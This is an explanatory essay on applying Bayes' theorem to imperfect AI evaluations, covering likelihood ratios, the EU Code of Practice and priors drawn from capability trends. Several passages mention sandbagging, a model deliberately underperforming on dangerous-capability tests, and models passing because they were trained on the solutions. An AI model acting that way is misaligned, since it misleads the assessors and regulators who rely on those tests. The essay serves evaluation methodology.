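# Bayesian updating on AI evaluation results when the tests are imperfect

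## What an AI evaluation can show, and what else assessors know

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer, a government institute or an outside researcher runs on an AI model to learn what it can do or how it tends to behave. Some evaluations test for dangerous properties, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or a tendency to deceive users. Companies and regulators use the results to decide whether and how a model should be released. Like a medical test, an evaluation can miss something that is present or report something that is absent.

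Bayesian updating is the standard method for learning from a fallible test. The assessor starts with a probability that the model has the property, based on what is already known, and revises it by an amount that depends on the result and on how often the test errs. A clean result should provide little reassurance if the test misses half the models that have the property, but it may nearly settle the question if the test hardly ever misses.

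### Capabilities and propensities

A capability is what a model can do when testers prompt it properly, give it the tools it needs and give it reason to try. MMLU-Pro is a familiar capability evaluation meant to gauge general understanding and reasoning. Testers give the model a large set of multiple-choice questions and report the share it answers correctly. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that a single question may draw on factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning at once, so a higher score does not show which ability has improved.

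A propensity is what a model tends to do, and how often, in a given kind of situation. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give an example from their work on risk aversion. The model chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, which is easy to work out. A model that repeatedly chooses the certain $10 or the 1% chance of $500 is therefore probably showing a propensity rather than getting the arithmetic wrong.

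The two properties also need different mathematics. For capabilities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from a standard formula in psychometrics, the science of measuring human abilities by tests:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's hidden level of capability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when θ equals b. Under this formula, more capability never lowers the chance of success. A propensity such as caution needs a different formula, because too much or too little of it can lead to a bad choice between the gambles. The researchers therefore multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only when θ, now the level of the propensity, lies inside a band. For the gamble question, the band runs from −3 to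 1 on their scale of risk aversion.

In experiments on six families of language models, the propensities the team estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and capability and propensity together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. The team studied four mild traits (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and a willingness to answer beyond one's knowledge) and deliberately pushed the models towards one end or the other of each. The method might not work as well on a tendency to deceive that nobody had induced.

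Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that a system with strong communication skills but little inclination to manipulate is less likely to succeed at persuasion. If a tester finds no successful manipulation, the model may lack either the skill or the inclination. If it lacks only the inclination, a different prompt or further training could change the result. To reduce this confusion, the team made its propensity questions easy, so that lack of ability would seldom explain an answer.

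### Why a score is an inference

The quantity θ is hidden, and the tester sees only answers. According to Jo and Wilson, nearly all current benchmarks rest, usually without saying so, on classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model in which the observed score φ is the true score plus random error:

φ = θ + ε

The error has an average of zero and no correlation with ability, so it washes out over enough questions. That is a tolerable assumption about people. Language models break it, because their answers shift systematically with the wording of a question, with the sampling settings and with the surrounding conversation. Jo and Wilson accordingly write the score on question i as

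φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s is the effect of the phrasing x, r the effect of the settings h, and g the effect of the context c. Adding questions shrinks the influence of ε. It does nothing about r and g if the settings and the context stay fixed for the whole run. The phrasing term averages out only when the wordings are a fair sample of the natural ones, and the author of a benchmark typically writes one wording per question by hand. A tester can thus report a score with a very narrow margin of error and still be some way off the true capability.

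For dangerous capabilities, a downward shift is more worrying than an upward one. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability, or its real tendencies, in a test. If testers do it badly, the score falls short of what a determined user could get out of the model. Sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, has the same effect. In both cases, the tester records a low φ for a model with a high θ.

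### Turning the question into yes or no

Assigning a probability to a model having a dangerous property requires a claim that is either true or false. Here the claim, H, is that the model has a stated capability or propensity at or above a stated threshold. For instance, H might be that a particular model, with a given set of tools, would complete at least 50% of a given family of network-intrusion tasks. The 50% refers to the model's true rate over the whole family, not its score on the forty or so tasks the tester ran.

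Splitting a continuous quantity in two this way discards information. Models with true rates of 49% and 51% fall on opposite sides of H although they are practically the same, while models at 51% and 95% are treated as equal. Less obviously, the test no longer has a single error rate, because the rate depends on which models are tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores scatter around the true rate with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that the tester declares a positive result at 50% or above. A model whose true rate is 60% then tests positive about 98% of the time, but a model at 51% does so only 58% of the time. If half the models for which H is true sit at 51% and half at 60%, the test catches 78% of them. If all of them sit at 60%, the same test catches 98%.

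An assessor who keeps a full probability distribution over θ avoids this loss, because they can use it to calculate the probability of H at any threshold. A single probability of H is not enough to recover the distribution. People accept the yes-or-no version largely because their decisions are also yes-or-no, such as whether a company releases a model or holds it back.

### Two error rates and two probabilities

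Cognitive diagnostic models, used in psychometrics, have exactly this structure. In these models, as Jo and Wilson describe them, a test-taker either has the skills that a question requires or does not. The slip probability is the chance that someone who has the skills answers wrongly, and the guess probability is the chance that someone who lacks them answers correctly. An evaluation as a whole has counterparts to both probabilities.

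A positive result indicates H, and a negative result does not. Sensitivity is the probability of a positive result if H is true. Specificity is the probability of a negative result if H is false. The table gives invented counts for 200 models whose true state is already known.

| | H true | H false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| Negative result | 8 | 144 | 152 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

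Each rate is calculated within a single column. The evaluation flags 32 of the 40 models for which H is true, a sensitivity of 80%, and clears 144 of the 160 for which H is false, a specificity of 90%. Neither rate depends on how the 200 models are divided between the columns.

An assessor with a fresh result wants the probability of H for the tested model, which comes from reading along a row. The prior, which is the probability of H before taking the result into account, is 40 in 200, or 20%, for a model drawn at random from this group. The posterior, which is the probability after taking the result into account, is 32 in 48 (about 67%) if the result is positive and 8 in 152 (about 5%) if it is negative. People easily confuse the posterior with the test's sensitivity. The sensitivity here is 80%, but the probability of H after a positive result is lower. If a different share of the group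 had the property, that probability could be higher than 80%, or far lower. A single number, the likelihood ratio, lets an assessor get from any prior to the posterior without drawing up a table.

The counts are hard to apply to one new model, because the assessor has no group of 200 from which to draw it. The model either has the property or does not. The prior therefore expresses how much confidence the available knowledge warrants, and competent people with somewhat different knowledge may well start from different priors. Filling in the columns is also hard, because it requires models whose true state is known independently of the test.

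### Two kinds of evidence in the EU Code of Practice

Assessors always know something before the test. They have read the research literature and seen what rival models can do, and they usually have some view on how fast the field is moving. European rules for the most advanced models call for both this background knowledge and testing, so combining them is a practical problem.

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Following a code of practice is one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the code, signing it is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to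 demonstrate compliance. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

The duties behind the code are mandatory. The Commission's AI Office has had enforcement powers over these providers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information late that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists safety, security and independent external evaluations among the subjects of those requests. If the information it receives is insufficient, the Office may run its own evaluation, and would then have to interpret the result as any other assessor would.

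The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides the analysis of each risk into several elements. Under Measure 3.1, signatories gather "model-independent information". The glossary, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines this as information that is not tied to a specific model and can inform the assessment of several. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy of the final text, gives the full list of suggested methods, which includes literature reviews, analyses of other models on the market, incident databases, forecasts of trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and panels of experts. Most of this information can inform a prior. Reviews of training data, which are also on the list, fit the definition rather poorly, since a company's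 training data would seem to be highly specific to its model.

Under Measure 3.2, signatories commit to testing the model's capabilities, propensities, effects and affordances (the tools, access and other circumstances that bear on what it can do) with methods that are at least state of the art. Examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model as an adversary would) and studies of how much the model improves human performance. An appendix commits signatories to minimising both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so the drafters plainly did not regard a low score as proof of low capability.

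But they did not require signatories to state a sensitivity or a specificity. The closest thing in the glossary is a suggestion that evaluators might measure statistical power, the chance that a test with a given number of trials will detect an effect of a given size. Power is related to sensitivity, but the usual calculation accounts only for chance variation. It does not account for sandbagging, and running more trials would not fix this, because a model that deliberately underperforms can do so on every task.

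Under Measure 3.4, signatories then estimate the probability and severity of harm. This estimate covers more than the probability of H, because a model with a dangerous capability does harm only if the safeguards fail and either someone misuses it or it acts badly on its own. H is still a natural part of the estimate. Under a neighbouring measure, signatories define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and the claim that a model has reached a given tier is an instance of H.

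The text leaves open how signatories should get from the evidence to the estimate. They must use state-of-the-art estimation methods and "take into account" the information they have gathered, including model-independent information and evaluation results. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. Zacherl reproduces the drafters' examples, which include a single score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry that pairs an unlikely event with a high impact, and a range of percentages set against a range of damage in euros. The text gives no rule for weighing a worrying forecast against a reassuring test. Two companies with the same literature and the same negative result could therefore rate the risk "moderate" and "critical" respectively, and both might comply with the wording of Measure 3.4.

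This openness has some merit. In their recitals, Samwald and colleagues describe the search for effective methods as an evolving challenge, and a formula fixed in 2025 could easily have forced companies to put numbers on error rates that nobody had measured. A made-up sensitivity of 90% is not obviously better than an honest "moderate". But GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that the existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make evaluations hard to compare across providers. I think a verbal rating makes this worse, because a reader cannot tell how much of it came from the test and how much from what the company already believed.

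The European Commission has continued to publish interpretations of the code, but on other points. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for risk and what resources they have. No Commission guidance on how to weigh model-independent information against evaluation results has surfaced since.

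## How one evaluation result changes a probability

The EU code leaves each company to decide how much weight to give a test result relative to its prior beliefs. Bayes' theorem provides a rule for this. For a yes-or-no claim such as H, an assessor who has a prior and knows the test's sensitivity and specificity can apply the rule with one multiplication.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

Let E stand for the result of the evaluation, whether positive or negative. By the theorem, the probability of H given that result is

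P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(E | H) is the probability of getting this result if H is true. P(H) is the prior, and P(E) is the probability of getting the result at all, whether or not H is true. The same theorem holds for not-H:

P(not-H | E) = P(E | not-H) × P(not-H) / P(E)

Dividing the top equation by the bottom one cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

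The probability of H divided by the probability of not-H is the odds of H, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed result if H is true divided by its probability if H is false. In words:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A test with two possible results has two likelihood ratios, LR+ for a positive and LR− for a negative:

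LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

LR− = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

For the 200 invented models from earlier, likelihood ratios give the same probabilities as the table of counts. In that example, LR+ is 0.8/0.1 = 8, LR− is 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22, and the prior odds are 1/4. A positive result raises the odds to 2. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the posterior is 2/3, or 67%. A negative result lowers the odds to 1/18, a probability of about 5%.

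The conversion to odds is easy to skip. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* warns doctors against multiplying a probability directly by a likelihood ratio. Multiplying 20% by 8 gives 160%, which is impossible. Multiplying 2% by 8 gives 16%, which looks reasonable and is close to the right answer of 14%, so someone who works mostly with rare conditions might never notice the mistake.

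Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper written during the Second World War but typeset only decades later, called the odds form the "factor principle" and used it to find the keys to ciphers. In his opening example, which uses figures he called "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate", one man in five dies of heart failure, two in three of those men die in bed, and only one in four of the others do. If a man died in bed, the factor in favour of heart failure is (2/3)/(1/4), or 8/3, which raises the odds from 1/4 to 2/3 and the probability from 20% to 40%.

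Dying in bed is evidence of heart failure because men with heart failure die there more often than men who die of other causes. It would not be enough that most men with heart failure die in bed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about attacks on AI models. If a method of attack succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 90% of the time against safe ones, a tester learns nothing from its success or failure about whether a model is safe.

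### Three tests and three priors

The following tests are invented. Test A has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.95, so it misses most models for which H is true but rarely gives a false positive. Test B has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95. Test C has a sensitivity of 0.40 and a specificity of 0.70. The table gives the posterior probability of H after each result, for priors of 2%, 50% and 90%.

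| Result | Likelihood ratio | Prior 2% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A positive | 8 | 14% | 89% | 98.6% |
| Test A negative | 0.63 | 1.3% | 39% | 85% |
| Test B positive | 19 | 28% | 95% | 99.4% |
| Test B negative | 0.053 | 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| Test C positive | 1.33 | 2.6% | 57% | 92% |
| Test C negative | 0.86 | 1.7% | 46% | 88.5% |

An assessor who is 90% sure that a model has a dangerous capability should still be 85% sure after a negative result on Test A, but only 32% sure if the negative result came from Test B instead. A company could truthfully report "no evidence of the capability" in either case, and a reader who did not know the test's sensitivity could not tell the two cases apart.

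On the scale doctors conventionally use for likelihood ratios, given in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, a ratio above 10 means a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease, 5 to 10 a moderate one, 2 to 5 a small one and 1 to 2 a minimal one. The bands for decreases are the reciprocals of these. A positive on Test A therefore produces a moderate change, either result on Test B a large one, and either result on Test C a minimal one. Even a large increase may not be conclusive. The ratio for a positive on Test B is well above 10, but someone who started at 2% should still think H more likely false than true.

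Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, also shows how the probability after a positive result depends on the prior, using a real test, the blood test for prostate cancer. It has a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.93, so LR+ is about 10.3. For an 80-year-old man with symptoms, Habibzadeh assumes a prior of 80%, and a positive result raises it to 98%. For a 25-year-old, he puts the prior at 0.5% in one passage and at 5% in another, and a positive result raises it to about 5% or about 34%, respectively.

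Likelihood ratios are convenient because the same pair can be used with any prior, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to the next. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, which found that specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed. A likelihood ratio measured on one set of AI models may likewise be wrong for another.

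### What "a weak test should barely shift a strong prior" means

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Turing measured these quantities in decibans. A value in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds or likelihood ratio, so adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten. A positive result on Test A adds 9.0 decibans and a negative result subtracts 2.0. A positive on Test B adds 12.8 and a negative subtracts 12.8, while a positive on Test C adds 1.2 and a negative subtracts 0.7. A prior of 50% is 0 decibans, a prior of 90% is +9.5, and a prior of 2% is −16.9.

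The size of the step depends only on the likelihood ratio. A negative on Test A moves everyone down by two decibans, whether they began convinced, doubtful or undecided. A strong prior therefore does nothing to reduce the force of the evidence. It does change what the step looks like in percentage points. If the prior is p and the likelihood ratio is L, the change in probability is

posterior − prior = p(1 − p)(L − 1) / (1 − p + pL)

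When L is close to 1, the denominator is also close to 1, and the probability changes by roughly p(1 − p)(L − 1). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a prior of 50%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 2%. A negative on Test C therefore lowers a prior of 50% by nearly 4 percentage points, a prior of 90% by 1.5 and a prior of 2% by 0.3.

A result whose likelihood ratio is close to 1 shifts the log-odds only slightly at any prior, and that shift changes the probability by fewer percentage points when the prior is close to 0 or 100%. A large relative change can also look small in percentage points. A negative result on Test B lowers the probability of H from 2% to about 0.1%, which is a drop of less than two percentage points but makes H nearly nineteen times less probable.

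Calling a whole test weak is misleading, because a test that misses most of the models it should catch can still provide useful evidence when it flags one. Test A misses 60% of the models that have the property, but a positive result raises the probability that a model has it from 2% to 14%. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have the property. Test A flags 8 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so 8 of its 57 positives are correct. Most positives are false, but a flagged model is still seven times as likely to have the property as an untested one.

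A negative result can also be more informative than a positive one. An invented test with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40 has an LR− of 0.125 but an LR+ of only 1.6, so a positive result is close to worthless. Habibzadeh accordingly advises doctors to use a highly specific test to confirm a disease and a highly sensitive one to rule it out. That is a good rule of thumb, but judging a test requires both error rates. A test with a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.05 flags 5% of models whether or not they have the property, so a positive result provides no evidence.

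AI evaluations seem to resemble Test A more than its mirror image. According to *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, current practice readily shows that a model can do something but rarely provides rigorous evidence that it cannot. An assessor with a prior of 90% that a model is capable should expect a negative on Test A 63.5% of the time, because the test misses most capable models. Because a negative is the expected result, it should change the assessor's probability only a little.

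Strong enough evidence can outweigh even an extreme prior. Turing imagined three intercepted messages, each with V as its 17th letter and G as its 18th, and asked whether the cipher had a rule that fixed those letters. He guessed that the prior probability of such a rule was 1 in 5,000,000. If the rule existed, all three messages would certainly show VG. If the letters were random, each message would have a 1 in 676 chance of showing VG, and all three would have a chance of about 1 in 309 million. The evidence is therefore about 309 million times more likely if the rule exists, and multiplying the prior odds by that factor gives odds of about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule.

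Turing then admitted that the argument was partly fallacious, because he had considered only two possibilities, a fixed rule and pure chance. For example, V and G might be the disguised form of a common pair such as TH. The same caution applies to any likelihood ratio, because the denominator must cover every way the result could arise if H is false. A model might pass a set of hacking tasks because it was trained on the solutions. If the tester calculated the specificity using only models that weren't trained on them, the calculated LR+ will be too high.

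### How sensitive a test must be for a negative to reassure

The same formula can be run backwards, to find how good a test must be before a clean result would bring the probability of H below some target. The posterior odds after a negative are the prior odds times (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. Setting these below the target odds and rearranging gives

sensitivity > 1 − specificity × (target odds / prior odds)

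With a prior of 90% (odds of 9) and a specificity of 0.95, a negative result brings the probability below 50% (odds of 1) only if the sensitivity exceeds 1 − 0.95/9, or about 0.89. It brings the probability below 10% (odds of 1/9) only if the sensitivity exceeds 1 − 0.95/81, or about 0.99. The table adds two other priors at the same specificity.

| Prior | Sensitivity needed to get below 50% | Sensitivity needed to get below 10% |
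|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.593 | 0.955 |
| 90% | 0.894 | 0.988 |
| 99% | 0.990 | 0.999 |

Raising the test's sensitivity from 0.894 to 0.988 cuts its miss rate by a factor of about nine, from about 10.6% of the models that have the property to about 1.2%. The miss rate is the more useful figure when the result is negative, since LR− is proportional to it.

Better specificity barely helps here. Eliminating false positives would lower the sensitivity needed to get from 90% to below 50% only from 0.894 to 0.889. Even with no false positives, a negative result from Test A would have a likelihood ratio of 0.60 and would lower the 90% prior only to 84%. A developer who wants a negative result to reassure sceptical outsiders should therefore work on elicitation, so that the test misses less.

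Specificity limits how much a positive result can raise the probability. Raising a prior of 2% above 50% takes a likelihood ratio greater than 49. Because Test A's sensitivity is 0.40, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.40/49, or about 0.8%, but it is 5%.

### Ignoring the prior and ignoring the result

People who update by intuition make two opposite errors. They may ignore the prior and go by the test alone, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. Or they may cling to the prior and move too little when the result comes in, which is known as conservatism. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, traces the classic demonstrations of base-rate neglect to Kahneman and Tversky in 1973 and Bar-Hillel in 1980, and those of conservatism to Edwards in 1968. Shavit also describes a general version of Bayes' rule, due to Grether, that has room for both errors. In logarithms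 it reads

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Correct updating has a and b both equal to 1. Someone who ignores the prior has a = 0 and in effect reads every answer from the 50% column of the table of posteriors, while someone who ignores the result has b = 0 and repeats the prior. After a positive on Test A with a prior of 2%, the first person says 89% and the second says 2%, but the correct probability is 14%. After a negative on Test A with a prior of 90%, the first says 39% and the second says 90%, but the correct probability is 85%.

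In this last case, the person who ignored the result is much closer to the correct probability, but only because a negative result from Test A is weak evidence. With Test B, the two answers would have been 5% and 90%, both badly wrong, since the correct probability would have been 32%.

*On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), summarising a review by Benjamin, describes base-rate neglect as leading to over-updating and conservatism as leading to under-updating. That fits cases where the result conflicts with the prior, but when the two agree, ignoring the prior can lead to under-updating. A positive result on Test A should raise a prior of 90% to 98.6%, but a person who ignores the prior would estimate 89% and be less sure of H than before the test.

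Professionals make both errors. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care. One question asked how likely a person with a positive result is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The likelihood ratio is 20 and the prior odds are 1/999, so the answer is about 2%, but the median reply was 95%.

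In other questions, the respondents estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test in a realistic case. Morgan and colleagues converted each person's estimates to odds and divided the odds after the test by the odds before it, which gave the likelihood ratio that the person had implicitly applied. For a negative mammogram, the median ratio was 1.0, so the typical respondent ignored the result, although the medical literature supports a ratio between 0.05 and 0.24. For a positive exercise stress test, used to detect poor blood supply to the heart, the median was 21, while the literature supports only 2.0 to 2.7.

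The same check would work on an AI assessor who states a probability before and after an evaluation. An assessor who went from 90% to 32% after a negative result on Test A would have applied a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, treating Test A as if it were Test B.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports a controlled experiment in which 500 people started with a prior of 50% and saw signals of 16 different strengths. They overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, and treated the very weakest as about twice as strong as they were. Overreaction changed to underreaction at signals that are right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If the paper's fitted curve also applied to the invented tests, people would treat a positive on Test B as having a likelihood ratio of about 7 instead of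 19, and would overreact slightly to a negative on Test C.

The stakes in that experiment were small, but Augenblick and colleagues found the same broad pattern in sports betting and in options on the S&P 500 share index, where people risked real money. The medical survey fits the pattern less well. As expected from the experiment, respondents underreacted to a negative mammogram, which is strong evidence. The strength of the stress test's evidence is just above the switching point, so we would expect respondents to underreact slightly, but they overreacted about eightfold. Training and habit probably matter too, and it isn't safe to assume that AI assessors will err in only one direction.

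Morgan and colleagues also found a case in which respondents updated roughly correctly but still overestimated the final probability, almost entirely because their prior was too high. Before a chest X-ray, they put the probability of pneumonia in one patient at 80%, while the literature supports 25% to 42%. Their median likelihood ratio for a negative X-ray was 0.3, in line with the evidence. After the negative result, they put the probability at 50%, when it should have been between 10% and 19%, and 72.5% of them would still have prescribed antibiotics.

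## Turning scaling trends, published research and expert opinion into a prior

The practitioners who overestimated the chance of pneumonia could have looked up how often similar patients turn out to have it. An assessor of a new AI model has no such statistic and must base the prior on less direct evidence, such as how fast models are improving, what researchers have found in similar models and what well-informed people expect. The assessor can use each of these sources to estimate the probability of H, but can't treat them as independent because they overlap.

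### Forecasting a score from a trend

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single measure of general capability called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, based on data from 1 September 2026. The trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

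To get a prior from such a trend, the assessor forecasts the new model's score, estimates how wrong the forecast could be, and calculates the chance that the score exceeds the level at which models acquire the dangerous capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast is 160, that its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, and that the threshold is 157. Then

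P(H) = Φ((160 − 157) / 3) = Φ(1) ≈ 84%

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

This calculation treats the threshold as known. An assessor would more realistically put it at 157 with a standard deviation of 4. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 and

P(H) = Φ(3 / 5) ≈ 73%

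The extra uncertainty pulls the probability towards 50%, so with a forecast of 154 it would have raised the prior from 16% to 27%. A better forecast of the score wouldn't help much here, because most of the uncertainty is about the threshold. Even if the assessor knew that the model would score exactly 160, the probability would be only 77%.

The invented standard deviation of 3 is close to the roughly 2.7 implied by Epoch's forecast. For 3 September 2026, Epoch forecast 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.7 would have a 90% interval of the same width. Epoch gets its interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and adding the usual scatter of models around it.

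However, the forecast applies only to a model that sets a record. Epoch fits the line to the 13 reasoning models that had the top score when they came out, and most releases score below it. In mid-August 2026, when the trend was at about 164.5, xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 157 and a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro 155. An assessor who used the trend to forecast any of these scores would have been at least seven points too high. A better starting point would be how far the developer's models usually are behind the frontier.

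The interval also assumes that the trend continues. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 142.7 in December 2024, more than three points above the upper limit of the interval around Epoch's line for non-reasoning models. Extending that line to June 2026 gives just under 144, almost 19 points below Claude Fable 5's score. An assessor can allow for such breaks by averaging over the cases where the trend holds and where it doesn't. If there is a 20% chance that the trend no longer holds, and H is 50% likely in that case, the prior of 73% becomes 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 50%, or 68%. Those figures are invented too, and the chance of a break is largely a matter of judgement.

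An assessor can base a prior on the computing power used to train a model instead of its release date. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate a score near the highest that models reach with a given amount of pre-training computation. They fitted these limits to earlier models and checked them against later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models within the limit differed from the intended share by less than 2%. In mathematics the limit kept rising, so an assessor who relied on the older curve would have set the prior too low for a capability that depends on mathematical reasoning.

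### Time horizons and the 16-hour limit

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the experts needed. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* update (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or longer, and put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days.

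That rate is roughly sevenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the same update, estimates current growth at about tenfold a year and forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The two estimates differ by about half a doubling over one year, and an assessor should include this difference in the forecast's error.

Because horizons grow by multiplication, the forecast and its error should be on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also takes logarithms of METR's horizons before looking for a trend. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an assessor forecasts a horizon of 10 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling, and H is the hypothesis that the horizon is at least 20 hours. Twenty hours is one standard deviation above the forecast, so the prior for H is 16%.

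Errors in the human completion times also affect the trend. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, estimated that correcting for them could lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent rate, while a 60% cut is nearly six months.

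Time-horizon measurements give little guidance at the top of their range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR added the warning on the day it published a horizon for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. An assessor can still forecast the chance of a 20-hour horizon, but METR's current tasks could not reliably confirm such a horizon. The newest points on the trend matter most to the forecast but are also the least certain.

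A trend can also fail within months. One team measured time horizons for problems that models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and it expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same team, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of the team's tasks, but even the low end of the wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes forecast for 2028.

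### Why general progress says little about one capability

H usually concerns one skill, and skills advance unevenly. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. It estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

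Even within software, a model's success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an attack depends on a step that the model always fails, the model's overall horizon is a poor guide to whether it can carry out the attack. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites a similar finding by Owen, who could predict models' combined score on a large collection of tasks but not their scores on individual tasks.

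The 4-point uncertainty about the threshold in the invented example represents this problem, and it may be too small for a little-studied capability. Assessors can reduce the uncertainty by looking at how earlier models did on tests of the capability itself.

### Results on similar models

Suppose researchers have tested the new model's predecessor. The assessor can split the prior into two cases:

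P(H) = P(H | predecessor had it) × P(predecessor had it) + P(H | predecessor lacked it) × P(predecessor lacked it)

In an invented example, an assessor is 60% sure, based on a published test, that the predecessor had the capability. This figure is itself a posterior, because the researchers' test was fallible too. If the new model is 95% likely to have the capability if the predecessor had it, and 30% likely if the predecessor did not, the prior for the new model is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 69%.

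Positive results about capabilities transfer to later models better than negative ones. A stronger successor can probably do what a weaker model could, and it may also have learned to do what the weaker model failed at. Results about propensities are harder to transfer in either direction, because further training can instil or remove a tendency without changing how capable the model is.

Results also transfer better between models that have more in common. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* describes a method that predicts performance across model families from a few underlying skills, but it needs results for smaller models in the same family as the model being predicted. A developer that has tested a small version of its new model therefore has better grounds for a prior than an outsider who has only results for a rival's models.

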